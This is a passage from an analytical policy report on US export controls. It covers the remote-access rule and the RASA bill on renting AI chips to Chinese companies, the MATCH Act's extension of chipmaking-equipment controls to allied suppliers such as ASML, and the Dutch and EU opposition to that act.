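The biggest gap is in the United States. A chip shipped from an American warehouse to a data centre in Texas is neither exported nor transferred within a foreign country. If the laboratory in Hangzhou lost its cluster in Johor, it could therefore rent the same number of B200s in Texas. It could even build the data centre itself, as Nanos and colleagues noted.

BIS also exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses the next video on TikTok or the next product in an online shop. It reasoned that these do not pose the same threat to national security. Even if that is true of the software, the chips that run it can also train a language model, and ByteDance does both kinds of work. A data centre operator may have to rely on its tenant to say which kind the chips are doing. The exemption could be very large if BIS accepts a company's description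 of its own work, but fairly small if BIS demands technical evidence.

Chinese tenants could also get access through licences. BIS will review applications to serve them case by case, while an application to ship a B200 to China faces a presumption of denial. The policy is therefore more open to a Chinese company renting the chip than to the same company buying it, although BIS said it wanted to bring its treatment of remote access closer to its controls on physical shipments. Officials could still refuse nearly every application to serve Chinese tenants, but the review policy doesn't require them to.

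### What a statute would add

Although BIS wrote its rule without RASA, the bill would still give the agency a firmer legal basis and wider reach. In 2014 BIS reaffirmed its 2009 opinion that renting out computing power is not an export. The law firm Wiley concluded in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the November rule narrows this position considerably without entirely overturning it. If BIS tried to punish a data centre company for keeping an old Chinese tenant, the company could quote those opinions in its defence.

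Such a company might have trouble suing, because ECRA exempts most BIS decisions from the usual lawsuits against federal agencies. It could still contest a penalty or argue that BIS had exceeded its authority under the law. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2024, judges have to decide what a statute means instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. RASA would write remote access into the statute, which would remove most of the basis for this argument.

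It would also let BIS close the gap in Texas. Both the House bill and McCormick's narrower version cover chips inside America, although McCormick's applies only to users abroad. Under either bill, BIS could require a licence for a rental already running for years, without having to find a shipment or a change of use.

BIS can easily undo its own rules. The November document itself repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had published in January 2025. BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, so the formal repeal eighteen months later made little difference.

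Controls can also become part of a trade negotiation. In September 2025 BIS extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. It suspended the change for a year that November, after Trump and Xi agreed to a trade truce. A president who wanted another deal with Beijing could offer to suspend the rule on rented chips too.

RASA would do less to prevent this than its supporters might hope. A later administration could not remove BIS's power over remote access without Congress, but it could stop using it. McCormick's version would also end the power after ten years. A law that banned certain rentals outright, or required officials to justify each licence to Congress, would be harder to undo. But under either chamber's version of RASA, a future administration that wanted strict limits would not have to argue about whether it had the authority to impose them.

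### The argument for letting Chinese companies rent

Some supporters of export controls, most prominently SemiAnalysis, think that renting is the wrong thing to restrict. On the day Huang resigned, Patel and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that RASA or a similar bill would advance without him there to resist it. They described themselves as "strong believers in some restrictions" but thought that politicians had not considered the consequences of this one. In their view, remote access earns money for American companies and lets Washington watch Chinese laboratories, and Washington can end it quickly. They prefer limits on chipmaking equipment like those in the MATCH Act.

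The argument is easiest to follow when renting out chips is compared with selling them to China. Once an H200 reaches a data centre in Shenzhen, American officials have little idea who uses it and no practical way to get it back. If the same chip is in Johor, its owner probably wants to buy more from Nvidia and so has a reason to cooperate.

The United States benefits from these rental contracts, but by less than their size suggests. When a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, Nvidia earns money from selling the chips, and the Malaysian owner collects the rent. If Nvidia can sell all the chips it makes, it loses little by selling the same chips to a buyer in Ohio instead. Supply was tight enough in January 2026 for BIS to insist that sales to China must not make American customers wait. The loss would be larger if supply caught up with demand, or if Chinese customers came to prefer Chinese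 chips and never returned.

The point about watching Chinese laboratories is harder to accept, at least for data centres in other countries. Providers usually cannot see what a customer is training, and a Malaysian provider had no general duty even to identify its customers to Washington. Two years into its investigation of Megaspeed, Commerce still had not established whether the company had diverted chips. Oversight should be much easier in Texas, where officials can get a court order for the provider's records. In Johor, officials would learn more under a licensing rule than they do from an unregulated market, since BIS could demand a customer's name and cluster size before approving the contract.

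SemiAnalysis is right that Washington can cut off a rented chip more easily than one that has been sold. But a laboratory can download a model it has already trained, which fits on a few hard drives, and run it on chips in China. Ending the rental would stop only further training and any service that still depended on the overseas chips. Washington would therefore have to act before a dangerous model existed, probably with little idea of what the laboratory was building.

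### How much Chinese laboratories rely on overseas chips

Opponents of renting say the chips help Chinese labs compete no matter who owns them. In *Jensen Huang Really Liked Selling China Advanced AI Chips*, Mowshowitz (2026) blamed Nvidia for helping China use advanced chips through smuggling and remote access. He argued that this had hurt America's position and pushed its AI companies to go faster, which made sensible AI policy harder. Whether he is right depends partly on how much Chinese labs would lose without the overseas chips.

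Chinese AI companies do seem to use a lot of rented chips. *AI: Threading the US/China Needle* (Parekh, 2026) cites a November Wall Street Journal report that giant data centres in Malaysia had become a key source of Nvidia computing for China's leading AI companies. Parekh, who writes a technology newsletter, argued that the US government had chosen most of this system, and for good reasons, so he did not see it as simply a case of evasion.

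These laboratories' heavy use of the chips does not show how far they would fall behind without them. Suppose a laboratory released a major model every six months, and losing all its overseas computing slowed it to one a year. If its researchers kept improving their methods at the same speed, each model would arrive later but contain more improvements, and the laboratory's lag might grow by only several months and then stay steady. But if each step forward needed a fixed amount of computing, the laboratory would take two steps every two years instead of four, and would keep falling further behind. The November rule should do less damage than a complete loss of access, because it leaves small clusters, licensed rentals and American data centres available.

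The early effects in Southeast Asia were stronger than the rule's wording would suggest. Nanos and colleagues cited a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that, by 4 December, Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. They also described reports that Dell and Supermicro could not deliver servers already ordered, that data centres with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and that banks had put loans for related projects on hold. These are second-hand reports from the first two weeks, and some shipments may resume once BIS grants licences. But the attempted chip sales suggest that operators do not expect to replace their Chinese tenants easily.

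Chinese laboratories were losing another legal source of chips. Nvidia disclosed that it had stopped shipping H200s to China two days before the rule took effect. A laboratory that cannot buy Nvidia's chips or rent many of them has to use the ones it already owns, look for smuggled ones or buy Chinese processors.

The reported reliance on Malaysian data centres supports both sides' arguments. It suggests that rented chips make a real difference to what Chinese laboratories can build, which is the main reason to restrict them. It also suggests that Washington has considerable power over those laboratories while they depend on American chips, and that it would lose much of that power by cutting them off. The case for the limits therefore looks stronger if the next year or two matter most, as they might if AI keeps advancing quickly. SemiAnalysis has a better case over a longer period, because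 losing access gives Chinese companies a reason to buy domestic chips, which are worse today but might catch up.

How soon those chips improve depends on the machines that Chinese factories can buy and keep running, so SemiAnalysis prefers limits on equipment. Congress could restrict both equipment and rentals. If it restricted only rentals, it would send customers to Chinese chipmakers, which could still buy much of their equipment from America's allies.

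## The MATCH Act: extending US limits on chipmaking machines to allied suppliers

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would give the Netherlands, Japan and other allies a deadline to restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment as tightly as the United States does. If an ally missed it, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to that country's machines. Members of both chambers introduced the bill in April 2026 with a 150-day deadline. A House committee later extended the deadline to 240 days and replaced what amounted to a ban on servicing machines in certain Chinese factories with a licence requirement.

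### Why the machines matter

A chip factory builds up circuits in layers on a disc of silicon. The hardest step is lithography, in which a machine uses light to print the pattern of each layer. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them. The Netherlands has never let ASML sell one to China. The next most advanced machines, called DUV immersion machines, use deep ultraviolet light, which has a longer wavelength, and pass it through a thin film of water to sharpen the image. ASML makes most of these machines and Nikon, in Japan, makes the rest.

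Chinese factories can make fairly advanced chips with immersion machines by printing a layer in several passes. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, made a processor for a Huawei phone this way in 2023. The method is slow and ruins more chips than extreme ultraviolet lithography does, but a country that cannot buy Nvidia's best processors may accept these drawbacks.

Machines are also easier to control than chips. Thousands of companies buy Nvidia processors, which are small enough to fit in a suitcase. A lithography machine is about the size of a bus, and its owner usually depends on the manufacturer for parts, software and visits from engineers. A government that can restrict the manufacturer therefore has some influence over the machine long after the sale.

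China already makes chips in very large numbers, but its most advanced factories still rely heavily on imported machines. Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, overstated this reliance when he said, "Without these tools, China can't make their own chips," in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026).

### How American and allied rules differ

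Since October 2022, American toolmakers have needed a licence to send their most advanced machines anywhere in China, or almost any equipment to a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips. American engineers have also needed a licence to work at those factories. The Netherlands and Japan introduced their own controls in 2023, which mostly required export licences for listed types of machine. These controls placed looser limits on which factories could buy other equipment and who could repair it.

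Suppose SMIC wants an etching machine for an advanced factory, and no government has put that type of machine on its export-control list. Lam Research, in California, would still need a licence to sell it one, and BIS would probably refuse. Tokyo Electron, in Japan, may be free to sell SMIC a similar machine. If it does, Lam loses the sale and SMIC still gets the equipment.

BIS could have tried to stop such sales without a new law. In December 2024 it extended the foreign direct product rule to some chipmaking equipment made abroad, but exempted the Netherlands, Japan and about thirty other countries. The MATCH Act would limit BIS's freedom to make such exemptions, as the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* suggests. The act would most affect ASML, Nikon and Canon, according to *New Momentum, Old Problems*, an analysis by the Washington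 think tank CSIS.

### Which machines and factories the bill covers

The two April bills are the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) and the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). Both would require BIS and the State Department to list the covered machines and factories within 60 days of enactment and to review the list every year.

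A machine or component belongs on the list if no country of concern makes enough equipment of that kind at a quality comparable to the market leader's. The reasoning is that a ban achieves little if the buyer can get an equally good machine at home. Under the Senate bill, Chinese quality is comparable if advanced chipmakers outside the countries of concern would be just as happy to use the Chinese machine, considering its cost, speed, reliability and precision. Volume is enough under the bill if it would meet 75% of the demand from all countries of concern. For example, if those countries wanted 200 machines of some type a year, the type would stay on the list unless China could make at least 150 of comparable quality.

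But both bills apply this test "as of the date of the enactment". If Chinese toolmakers learned to make a listed machine two years later, it would apparently stay on the list. The House committee deleted those words, so under its version an annual review could remove such a machine.

Both April bills also name equipment that the list must include:

- chipmaking equipment that already needs a licence for export to a country of concern;
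- all DUV immersion lithography machines;
- machines that make the vertical connections used in stacked chips, etch silicon at very low temperatures, or deposit cobalt;
- a BIS category of less advanced equipment, except for items that officials find do not meet the test.

Chinese companies anywhere in the country would be unable to buy these machines under what the bills call a "countrywide control". BIS would have to refuse a licence whether a factory made AI processors or simple chips for washing machines.

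A stricter control would bar anyone from sending certain factories any item under US jurisdiction, even an ordinary pump or circuit board that other Chinese factories could import freely. These include factories that make advanced chips and all the factories of SMIC, Huawei, the contract chipmaker Hua Hong, and the memory companies CXMT and YMTC. The control would also cover Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment, because they could otherwise import foreign parts and build replacements for the banned machines.

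The April drafts also cover the factories of any company that has a joint venture, research agreement or "similar type of arrangement" with one of those Chinese firms. This part of the definition has no limit on location. Read literally, it could cover a European chipmaker's factory in Germany if the chipmaker had signed a research agreement with Hua Hong. The sponsors probably did not intend such a broad reach, and the House committee removed the clause.

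The bill makes an exception for foreign companies already manufacturing in China, such as Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC. They could keep importing covered machines for factories that existed when the bill became law, as long as those factories stayed foreign-owned and foreign-operated. Samsung, for example, could not equip a new factory in China with immersion machines.

### What allies would have to do in 150 days

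American officials would have to start negotiating with allied governments as soon as the bill became law. They would ask each ally that makes covered machines to block exports of those machines to anywhere in China, and of anything else under American jurisdiction to the covered factories. They would also ask each of these allies to stop its companies from servicing equipment there.

Both bills would accept allied policies that differ from the American regulations but have "the same practical effect". The Netherlands could perhaps meet this standard under its existing law by refusing every relevant licence, but requiring licences and then granting most of them would not be enough. BIS and the State Department would judge the results together.

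After 90 days, officials would brief Congress on the talks, including any incentives that might persuade an ally to agree. Neither bill provides money or trade concessions for this purpose. The Senate bill says that a diplomatic agreement is the best and most lasting solution, but that statement has no legal force.

Commerce would also have to tighten its rules for American companies by day 150, applying the countrywide control to every covered machine made in the United States and comprehensive restrictions to every covered factory. American toolmakers would therefore lose some sales that are legal today, though the bill is meant to stop foreign rivals from taking those sales.

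The House and Senate bills differ on what happens at the deadline. Under the House bill, officials must either certify that all the allied suppliers have aligned or give Congress a list of those that have not. Commerce must then extend American controls to the listed countries. The Senate bill would have officials decide on each ally separately. Before Commerce could extend controls to the Netherlands, for example, BIS and the State Department would have to certify that they had exhausted diplomacy and that more delay would materially harm national security.

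If talks with the Dutch were going slowly but reasonably well on day 150, officials might be unable to certify either that the Netherlands had aligned or that diplomacy had failed. The Senate bill does not say what should happen then, so an administration that wanted to avoid a quarrel with an ally could keep talking. It would have less room to do so under the House text.

Both bills allow one extension of up to 90 days. To use it, officials must certify that the delay serves national security and that the ally is taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards equally strict controls. They must also tell Congress what they have done to keep China from stockpiling machines in the meantime. The Defense and Energy secretaries must agree.

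If an ally later aligned its rules with US controls, Commerce could lift the American controls on that ally's exports. If the ally was then found to have weakened its rules, Commerce would have 60 days from that finding to restore the American controls.

### How American law would reach a machine built abroad

The bill would have Commerce extend American jurisdiction to "all allied chipmaking tools built with American technology" (FDD Action, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act*, 2026). The bill offers several legal grounds for this, and a modern machine would almost certainly fall under at least one.

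One is the foreign direct product rule, which could cover a machine that ASML assembles in the Netherlands with controlled American software or technology. It could also cover the machine if the plant that makes it, or a major component of that plant, is a product of such technology.

The amount of American content is another basis for US jurisdiction. A foreign product going to China normally stays outside it on this basis if controlled American parts and software make up no more than 25% of the product's value, or $15 million for a $60 million machine. The MATCH Act would lower the threshold to zero, so a single controlled part worth $500 would bring the machine under US jurisdiction. The House bill counts only controlled American content, while the Senate bill counts any American content.

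A manufacturer could try to replace the American parts in its machines, but the bill also covers foreign machines that contain computer chips. It presumes that those chips were designed or made with American technology, software or equipment. Lithography machines contain many chips, so the bill could cover one even if it has no American parts.

Commerce could also restrict components instead of the finished machine. Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, makes light sources for ASML's deep ultraviolet machines. BIS could bar Cymer from supplying a light source for any machine bound for a covered factory. ASML would then have to find another supplier or cancel the sale, and BIS would not need to claim jurisdiction over the whole machine.

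Servicing is harder to control because a Dutch engineer can travel to Shanghai with a laptop and export nothing American. The bill directs Commerce to require a licence for the work anyway. It defines servicing to include repairs, calibration, software updates, training and remote advice, so ASML could not avoid the rule by having someone in Veldhoven guide a Chinese technician through the work.

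### One machine in use and another on order

Suppose the House bill as introduced became law on 31 December 2026. SMIC already has an ASML immersion machine running in an advanced factory in Shanghai and has ordered another. ASML needs a Dutch licence to deliver the new machine. Assume the Dutch government is willing to grant one.

Nothing changes for either machine on the first day. American officials have until day 60, 1 March 2027, to list the covered equipment and factories. They effectively have to include these two machines, because the bill names all immersion machines and covers SMIC's factories.

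Until day 150 (30 May), the bill does not stop ASML from delivering the new machine or servicing the old one. SMIC therefore has a strong incentive to ask for early delivery and buy as many spare parts as it can. A longer deadline gives diplomats more time to reach an agreement, but it also lets Chinese factories prepare for longer.

If the Netherlands has aligned its controls with US controls by 30 May, the Dutch government refuses the export licence and ASML cannot deliver the new machine. ASML must also stop servicing the old one. Both restrictions come from Dutch law, so the US does not need to extend its own controls to Dutch exports.

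If the Netherlands has not aligned its controls with US ones, officials name it in the list they send to Congress, and Commerce must write new regulations. The bill sets no separate deadline for these. Once they take effect, ASML needs a US licence for the new machine, and BIS must refuse the application. The bill makes no exception for orders signed before it became law, although BIS might allow one for machines already on their way.

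ASML could ship the machine with only its Dutch licence, but it would risk fines and the loss of its American suppliers. That would be a serious threat because ASML also has a large business outside China.

SMIC could keep using the old machine, but ASML's engineers, whether in Shanghai or Veldhoven, could no longer repair it, update its software or help SMIC adjust it. The machine might run for a long time if nothing important broke, and SMIC's own technicians could do some of the work. Over time, SMIC would probably get fewer good chips from it. The speed of the decline would depend on SMIC's stock of parts and the skill of its staff.

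The House committee's version would move the deadline to 28 August, and a waiver could extend it to 27 October. BIS would still refuse the new machine in nearly all cases, but it could allow ASML to service the old one.

Even then, ASML might not be able to bring the parts it needed. The committee relaxed the policy on servicing but kept the ban on exporting items under US jurisdiction to the factory. BIS might therefore approve an engineer's visit to recalibrate the machine while a replacement circuit board remained banned. The bill does not explain how the two rules fit together. BIS could resolve this by treating parts as a form of servicing, and that decision might matter as much to SMIC as the committee's change.

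### Sponsors and the first changes

Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the House bill, H.R. 8170, on 2 April 2026 with ten original cosponsors, five from each party. They included John Moolenaar, Bill Huizenga and Mike Lawler, who are also involved in other chip bills. The bill later had 19 Republican and nine Democratic cosponsors, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026).

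Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, introduced the Senate version, S. 4281, on 13 April with Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat; Jim Risch, an Idaho Republican; and Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader. The Senate sent it to the Banking Committee.

Baumgartner rewrote his bill before the House Foreign Affairs Committee considered it. His replacement text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), introduced the 240-day deadline and the looser servicing rule. The committee approved the bill by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). Only two of the 22 measures considered that day drew more votes against. The committee adopted a further Baumgartner amendment by voice vote, so the approved bill differs from his replacement text.

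In June, Baumgartner proposed adding the bill to the House defence bill through his U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The main differences are these:

| | House bill, 2 April | Senate bill, 13 April | House committee substitute, 20 April | Proposed House defence bill amendment, 16 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days | 240 days |
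| Longest extension | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| Licences to sell covered machines | Refused | Refused | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Licences for servicing in covered factories | Refused | Refused | Required, but no policy of refusal | Required, but no policy of refusal |
| Low-temperature etching and cobalt machines | Named | Named | Not named | Not named |
| Huawei and Hua Hong | All factories covered | All factories covered | Not named | Not named |
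| Expiry | Five years | None | Five years | Five years |

The servicing change is the clearest concession to toolmakers. The April bills would have effectively banned servicing by requiring a licence and telling Commerce to refuse it. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmakers amend new restrictions on Chinese chipmakers* reported, citing Reuters, that the revised bill kept the licence requirement but dropped the blanket presumption of refusal. The revised bill does not tell officials to approve servicing either, so a strict administration could refuse every application, while a more lenient one could let Chinese factories keep their machines in good order for years.

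The committee's text still seems to cover every grade of DUV immersion machine, including ASML's, although it no longer names them. It refers instead to entries in BIS's control list, one of which covers lithography machines that can print very fine features. The bill tells officials to ignore that entry's condition on overlay (how accurately a machine lines up one layer with the next). Makers of low-temperature etching equipment gained more from the committee's changes than ASML did, because officials would no longer have to include all such equipment.

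Huawei and Hua Hong also benefited, because the committee's text covers their factories only if they make advanced chips or fall under another part of the definition. The text still covers SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, which it identifies by reference to an earlier defence law, but only where American controls already applied on 1 January 2026. It is unclear whether this condition applies to the company or to each factory. If it applies to the company, a SMIC factory making simple chips for cars could be covered because of what SMIC does elsewhere.

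The committee also added protections for American toolmakers. Commerce could not use the waiver in a way that harmed their technological lead over allied competitors. Under another clause, nothing in the bill directs officials to impose unilateral controls while an ally's rules have a weaker practical effect. That clause is hard to reconcile with the instruction to tighten American rules by day 240. If the attempt to control Dutch machines failed, Lam or Applied Materials could cite it to argue that Congress had not meant to restrict American companies alone.

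The longer deadline also created a timing conflict. On day 180, officials must certify to Congress that all covered exports need an American or allied licence, under a presumption of denial, but they have until day 240 to put those rules in place. If an ally uses its full time, American officials could be unable to make the certification honestly.

### The defence bill versions

Baumgartner's June amendment kept most of the committee's text but made a few diplomatic concessions. American officials would consult allies when choosing which machines to control, and could submit some certifications and reports to Congress confidentially. An ally could then tighten its rules without a public announcement that it had met US demands, which might make agreement easier for a Dutch or Japanese government that did not want to appear to be taking orders.

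The same amendment changed the test for covered machines so that it compares Chinese equipment with what the United States and its allies make, instead of with the global market leader's product. The amendment also removed the clause that automatically included every machine already subject to strict licensing, but kept the specific entries from BIS's control list.

The House passed its defence bill in July while the Senate's was stalled (Breaking Defense, *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate*, 2026). The July news report that Senator Jim Banks's office reposted did not specify whether the Senate's package of amendments would use MATCH's 150-day text or the House committee's less strict version.

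The choice of version would decide whether ASML lost most of its Chinese servicing work or had to ask Washington's permission to continue it. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) put the company's sales at risk at up to $9 billion. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, thought in December that the bill was still too broad. He said it needed more changes and might slip into 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The Dutch trade minister was on his way to Washington to argue against the bill.

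## How allies, toolmakers and China have responded to the MATCH Act

The Netherlands has led the opposition to the MATCH Act, with support from several other EU governments. Dutch ministers share the American worry about China's access to advanced chipmaking technology, but they object to Congress deciding what a Dutch company may sell. China also opposes the bill and has issued a decree that would let it punish companies for obeying foreign laws of this kind.

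### The Dutch campaign

Dutch ministers lobbied against the bill within weeks of its introduction. During the king and queen's visit to the United States in the spring, Prime Minister Rob Jetten and two ministers warned that such broad measures could cut toolmakers' revenue and weaken their market position. Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma (2026) describe these contacts in *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, a member of parliament's questions and the government's replies of 12 May. By then the government had raised its objections with both Congress and the Trump administration.

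The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, explained the legal position more fully in written answers to parliament on 15 June. Dutch export controls rest on the EU's Dual-Use Regulation, which covers goods with civilian and military uses. Sjoerdsma (2026) said that under this law Dutch policy treats all countries alike, that officials judge every licence application on its merits, and that an export control is not an export ban. By contrast, the MATCH Act would have allies presume against every application from a few named countries. He would not say which European laws the government might use to protect companies if the bill passed, and he did not directly answer whether a servicing ban could expose ASML to breach-of-contract claims.

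Later that month, Sjoerdsma met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and members of Congress in Washington, as van Gerven (2026) reported in *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*. A week earlier, Bloomberg had reported that Lutnick was accusing ASML of getting around the existing restrictions, because one of its most sophisticated machines had supposedly reached China. ASML denied the accusation. According to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026), Sjoerdsma said after the talks that export control works best when countries cooperate "out of conviction", and that the Netherlands was already working closely with the United States without being forced to.

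By November the government was fighting the defence bill as much as the MATCH Act itself. It told POLITICO that the bill's reach was unacceptable between partners, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. On 26 November, Sjoerdsma told parliament that attaching the bill to the defence package had made it much more likely to pass soon. "Our main priority now is therefore to prevent this linkage," he said, or to undo it, as Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) quoted him. (Xinhua is China's state news agency.)

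In the same debate, Sjoerdsma said that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might become unable to do any business in China (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). The second claim is probably too strong, because the bill would let ASML keep supplying the existing Chinese factories of foreign companies such as Samsung, and the House committee's version would let it apply for servicing licences. But nobody outside the negotiations knew which version would end up in the defence bill, and Sjoerdsma said the cabinet was preparing for it to pass.

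On 27 November, ten members of the Dutch parliament submitted a motion calling on the government to press the European Commission to publicly reject the bill's extraterritorial provisions, which would apply to conduct outside the United States. The parliament also decided to write directly to Congress, a step that Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (2026) described as unusual.

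On 2 December in Paris, Jetten called it "extremely unwise" for Congress to consider such "unilateral and extra-jurisdictional measures". Beside him, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said that Europe must show solidarity with a member state under economic pressure, but did not mention the United States. Jetten planned to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami, according to Reuters' *Dutch PM calls proposed US curbs on chipmaking exports to China* (2026). On 4 December he announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026).

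Sjoerdsma gave up his place on the royal couple's state visit to Qatar to fly to Washington on 9 December, according to Nieuws.nl's *Sjoerdsma met spoed naar VS om ASML-exportbeperking* (2026). The Dutch news agency ANP expected Congress to vote in mid-December and thought the bill almost certain to pass if it stayed in the defence package (Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026)).

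### Support from the rest of the EU

The Dutch government had good reason to involve the EU. Each EU country issues its own export licences, so the Dutch can approve or refuse an ASML sale alone, but the EU sets trade policy for all its members. If the United States penalised ASML, any tariff or other trade measure in response would have to come from the EU.

EU trade ministers discussed relations with the United States at a meeting on 30 November. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, joined them by video, according to the Council of the EU's *Foreign Affairs Council (Trade)* (2026). Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), citing POLITICO, reported that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position and that several ministers raised the bill with Greer.

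Two German companies supply parts for ASML's machines. Zeiss makes the optics and Trumpf supplies lasers, so both would lose orders if ASML sold fewer machines. Zeiss said the American measures would place a disproportionate burden on European high-tech companies and could disrupt supply chains.

Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said after the meeting that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". He offered closer coordination with Washington "on an equal footing", and said the EU's own controls were effective and that "there is no leakage".

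Lutnick would dispute Šefčovič's claim that nobody breaks the European rules, but the claim also doesn't address much of the American complaint. The MATCH Act's sponsors mainly want to stop sales and repairs that European law allows. SMIC, for example, did not need smuggled equipment to make its 2023 processor for Huawei, because ASML had been free to sell it immersion machines. The sponsors could be right that the European rules let China buy too much, even if nobody breaks them.

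Governments were less clear about what they would do if the bill passed. Sjoerdsma wanted a joint European response. The French trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, told Bloomberg that he was not ruling out any of the EU's instruments but that Paris would not "react impulsively", according to *US bid to extend China tech curbs* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

One such instrument is the EU's Blocking Statute of 1996, which can forbid European companies to obey particular foreign laws. The EU used it in 2018 when the United States restored sanctions on Iran, but large European companies left Iran anyway because they feared losing access to American customers and banks. ASML depends on American suppliers as well as customers, so it might also follow American law despite the statute. The EU also has an Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023,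 which lets it respond to economic pressure with tariffs or limits on public contracts. Five governments have objected to the draft law, but using the instrument against the United States would need much broader support among member states.

### How much toolmakers earn in China

ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, down from 29% in 2025. The Dutch parliamentary question cited 33% for 2025, which seems to be China's share of new machine sales alone. The companies' figures come from their annual reports for financial years ending in 2025, and the sums for the other four companies are rounded from their reported shares.

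| Company | Country | Year ended | China's share of revenue | Revenue from China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo Electron | Japan | March 2025 | about 42% | about ¥1 trillion |
| Lam Research | United States | June 2025 | about 34% | about $6.2 billion |
| KLA | United States | June 2025 | about 33% | about $4 billion |
| Applied Materials | United States | October 2025 | about 30% | about $8.5 billion |
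| ASML | Netherlands | December 2025 | 29% | €9.5 billion |

China's share of ASML's sales has fallen largely because customers elsewhere are buying more machines to meet the demand for AI chips, not because its Chinese business is disappearing. The company had record sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If China accounted for 20% of that, ASML would at that rate earn about €9.4 billion a year there, roughly the same as in 2025.

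The same growth makes the threat to ASML less severe. Nicole Maes, a Dutch member of parliament, called the bill "disastrous for ASML, and therefore also for the Dutch economy". If ASML had lost a fifth of its third-quarter sales, it would still have sold about €9.4 billion worth of machines and services, well above the €7.5 billion it sold in the same quarter of 2025. The loss would be large, and it would hurt some suppliers more than ASML. But ASML could survive it, because its quarterly profit has just risen from €2.1 billion to €5 billion.

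ASML earns much less from servicing than from new machines. Servicing and upgrades brought in €8.2 billion worldwide in 2025, out of total sales of about €32.7 billion. If the 33% figure refers to new machines, they brought in about €8.1 billion in China, which leaves about €1.4 billion for servicing machines already there. ASML had nearly 1,400 lithography and measurement machines in the country by the end of 2023, according to the head of its Chinese business. The servicing rules therefore matter more to the Chinese factories that use those machines than to ASML's profits.

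Japan also has a great deal at stake, through Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon, but its government does not appear to have publicly opposed the bill as the Dutch have. It may be making its case privately. It also has less reason to side with Beijing, because relations between the two countries have been poor since November 2025, when the Japanese prime minister said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could justify a Japanese military response. If Japan agreed to match the American rules, the Netherlands would be the main supplier holding out and would find it harder to argue that the American demands were unreasonable.

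The MATCH Act would restrain American toolmakers' foreign rivals, but the toolmakers would also lose some of their own sales. They and their trade association, SEMI, have argued for years that the United States should impose controls together with its allies rather than alone. Lam might do best under an agreement that bound Tokyo Electron to the present American rules, and would do worst if the United States tightened its rules at home and then failed to enforce them abroad. The House committee seems to have added its protections for American companies with this danger in mind.

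### Whether one ally may set another's export policy

The Dutch government mainly argues that each country is responsible for its own export laws. Americans, including most members of Congress, would probably make the same argument if the Dutch parliament told the US company Lam Research not to sell an etching machine to Saudi Arabia because the machine contained a Dutch valve.

The usual American reply is that ASML's machines depend on American technology, and that a country may set conditions on what it supplies. This argument has some merit. The United States can clearly decide whether Cymer may export its light sources from San Diego, and American government laboratories did much of the early research behind extreme ultraviolet lithography. A company that builds its products with another country's technology accepts some risk that the country will restrict their use.

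Washington has used this power over ASML before. In October 2023, BIS extended its controls to some of ASML's immersion machines bound for advanced Chinese factories, however little American content the machines had. The Netherlands did not yet require licences for those models. In September 2024 the Dutch government began requiring them, so ASML could apply in The Hague instead of Washington. This precedent helps the bill's supporters, because American pressure led to a rule that the Dutch then adopted. But it covered only a few models going to certain factories, whereas the MATCH Act would cover every immersion machine that a Chinese company might buy, even for making simple chips.

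The American argument is also stronger for some parts of the bill than for others. The United States can reasonably control a light source made in California. Its case is weaker for controlling the sale of a €60 million Dutch machine because of one cheap American component, and weaker still for requiring a licence for a Dutch engineer who travels to Shanghai and takes nothing American with him. In the engineer's case, the United States would be relying mostly on ASML's need for American suppliers and customers.

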